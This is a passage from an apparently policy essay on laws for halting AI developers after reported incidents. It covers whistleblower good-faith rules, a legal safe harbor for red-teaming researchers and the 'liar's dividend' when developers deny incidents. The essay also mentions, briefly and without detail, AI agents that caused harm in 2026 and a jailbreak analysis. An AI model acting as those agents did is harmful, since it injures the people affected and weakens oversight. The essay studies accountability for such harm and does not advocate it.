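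Britain's experience suggests that the law should not also demand a pure motive. Its 1998 whistleblower law originally required disclosures to be made "in good faith". In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), an employee lost her protection because the tribunal found that she had made allegations about her manager out of personal antagonism, even though she reasonably believed them. Parliament removed the requirement in 2013, and a tribunal can now only reduce compensation by up to 25% for bad faith. The old rule gave employers a reason to attack the whistleblower's character instead of addressing the allegation. Something similar happened to Katie Moussouris, whose politics drew more official attention than her analysis of the Fable 5 jailbreak.

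Outside researchers have less protection. They often have to break a developer's terms of service to find a flaw, so the developer can close their accounts or threaten to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research or suspend the researchers' accounts. A researcher with that protection would have less reason to hide how many attempts a test took. The promise could depend on disclosing those attempts, so that a rival's consultant who concealed them would lose its protection.

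### When a developer calls a real incident fake

The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in a 2019 article on deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI. The term refers to the advantage liars gain when people know that evidence can be faked and so doubt real evidence. A developer whose model has caused harm could try to exploit that doubt by saying that an activist staged the event or that a competitor doctored the logs.

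In a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot, the family's lawyers cited a recorded interview in which Elon Musk praised the car's self-driving abilities. Tesla's lawyers responded in 2023 that they could not vouch for the recording because Musk, like many public figures, was a target of deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument deeply troubling because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for what they had really said. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about the statements under oath.

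Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the effect in *The Liar's Dividend* with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely called a report misinformation gained support if the report was in writing, but mostly not if it included video. The result may not carry over to AI companies, since voters may be more loyal to a party than users are to a company. Still, most evidence about AI incidents is in writing, as logs, transcripts and screenshots, so it may be especially easy to deny.

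A bare denial should not change an official's estimate if guilty and innocent developers would both issue one. In that case, an official who thinks there is an 80% chance that an incident is genuine should still think so after the developer calls it staged. The estimate should change if the developer opens records that an innocent developer could easily produce and a guilty one could not, such as a session log showing a hidden human instruction, backed by hashes that the developer had already sent to an outside body.

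A halt rule can require a developer that alleges staging to give the investigator the relevant records by a fixed deadline. If the developer refuses, the authority should be allowed to assume that the records would have hurt the developer's case. American civil courts do something similar when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence to keep it from an opponent. A developer that lost records through ordinary deletion should not face the same assumption, or false claimants would target companies with poor archives.

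False denials should carry a penalty as well. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But the penalty applies only to large developers and is capped at $1 million per violation, about 13 minutes of revenue for a company with $40 billion in annual sales.

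### Which danger is greater

No public evidence shows that a false incident has ever halted a frontier AI developer. Nothing stopped the system in most of the harmful incidents that Perez studied, although a sample of harmful incidents can hardly include needless halts. Several developers also took days or weeks to recognise or disclose what their agents had done in 2026. On this record, missing a real danger is more common than halting for a false one, and a law that mainly punished claimants would make the first failure worse.

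The limited research on false reports in other fields gives reason not to treat an unproven claim as a lie. Nico Trocmé and Nicholas Bala (2005) analysed a national sample of Canadian child-welfare investigations from 1998. Investigators could not substantiate more than a third of the allegations, but they judged only 4% of all cases to be intentionally false. In custody or access disputes, the figure was 12%. These are investigators' judgments about a very different problem, but they suggest that a strong motive can make deliberate lies much more common, though still a minority of claims.

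The drug petitions suggest that false AI claims may not stay rare. No existing law gives a competitor a reliable way to stop a frontier developer for months, so few companies have had reason to try. A rule that gave competitors such a way would create the same incentive that brand-name drug makers had, and its drafters should expect similar behaviour. From the outset, they could require companies to make certifications like those in drug petitions, while keeping a simple, protected channel for individuals.
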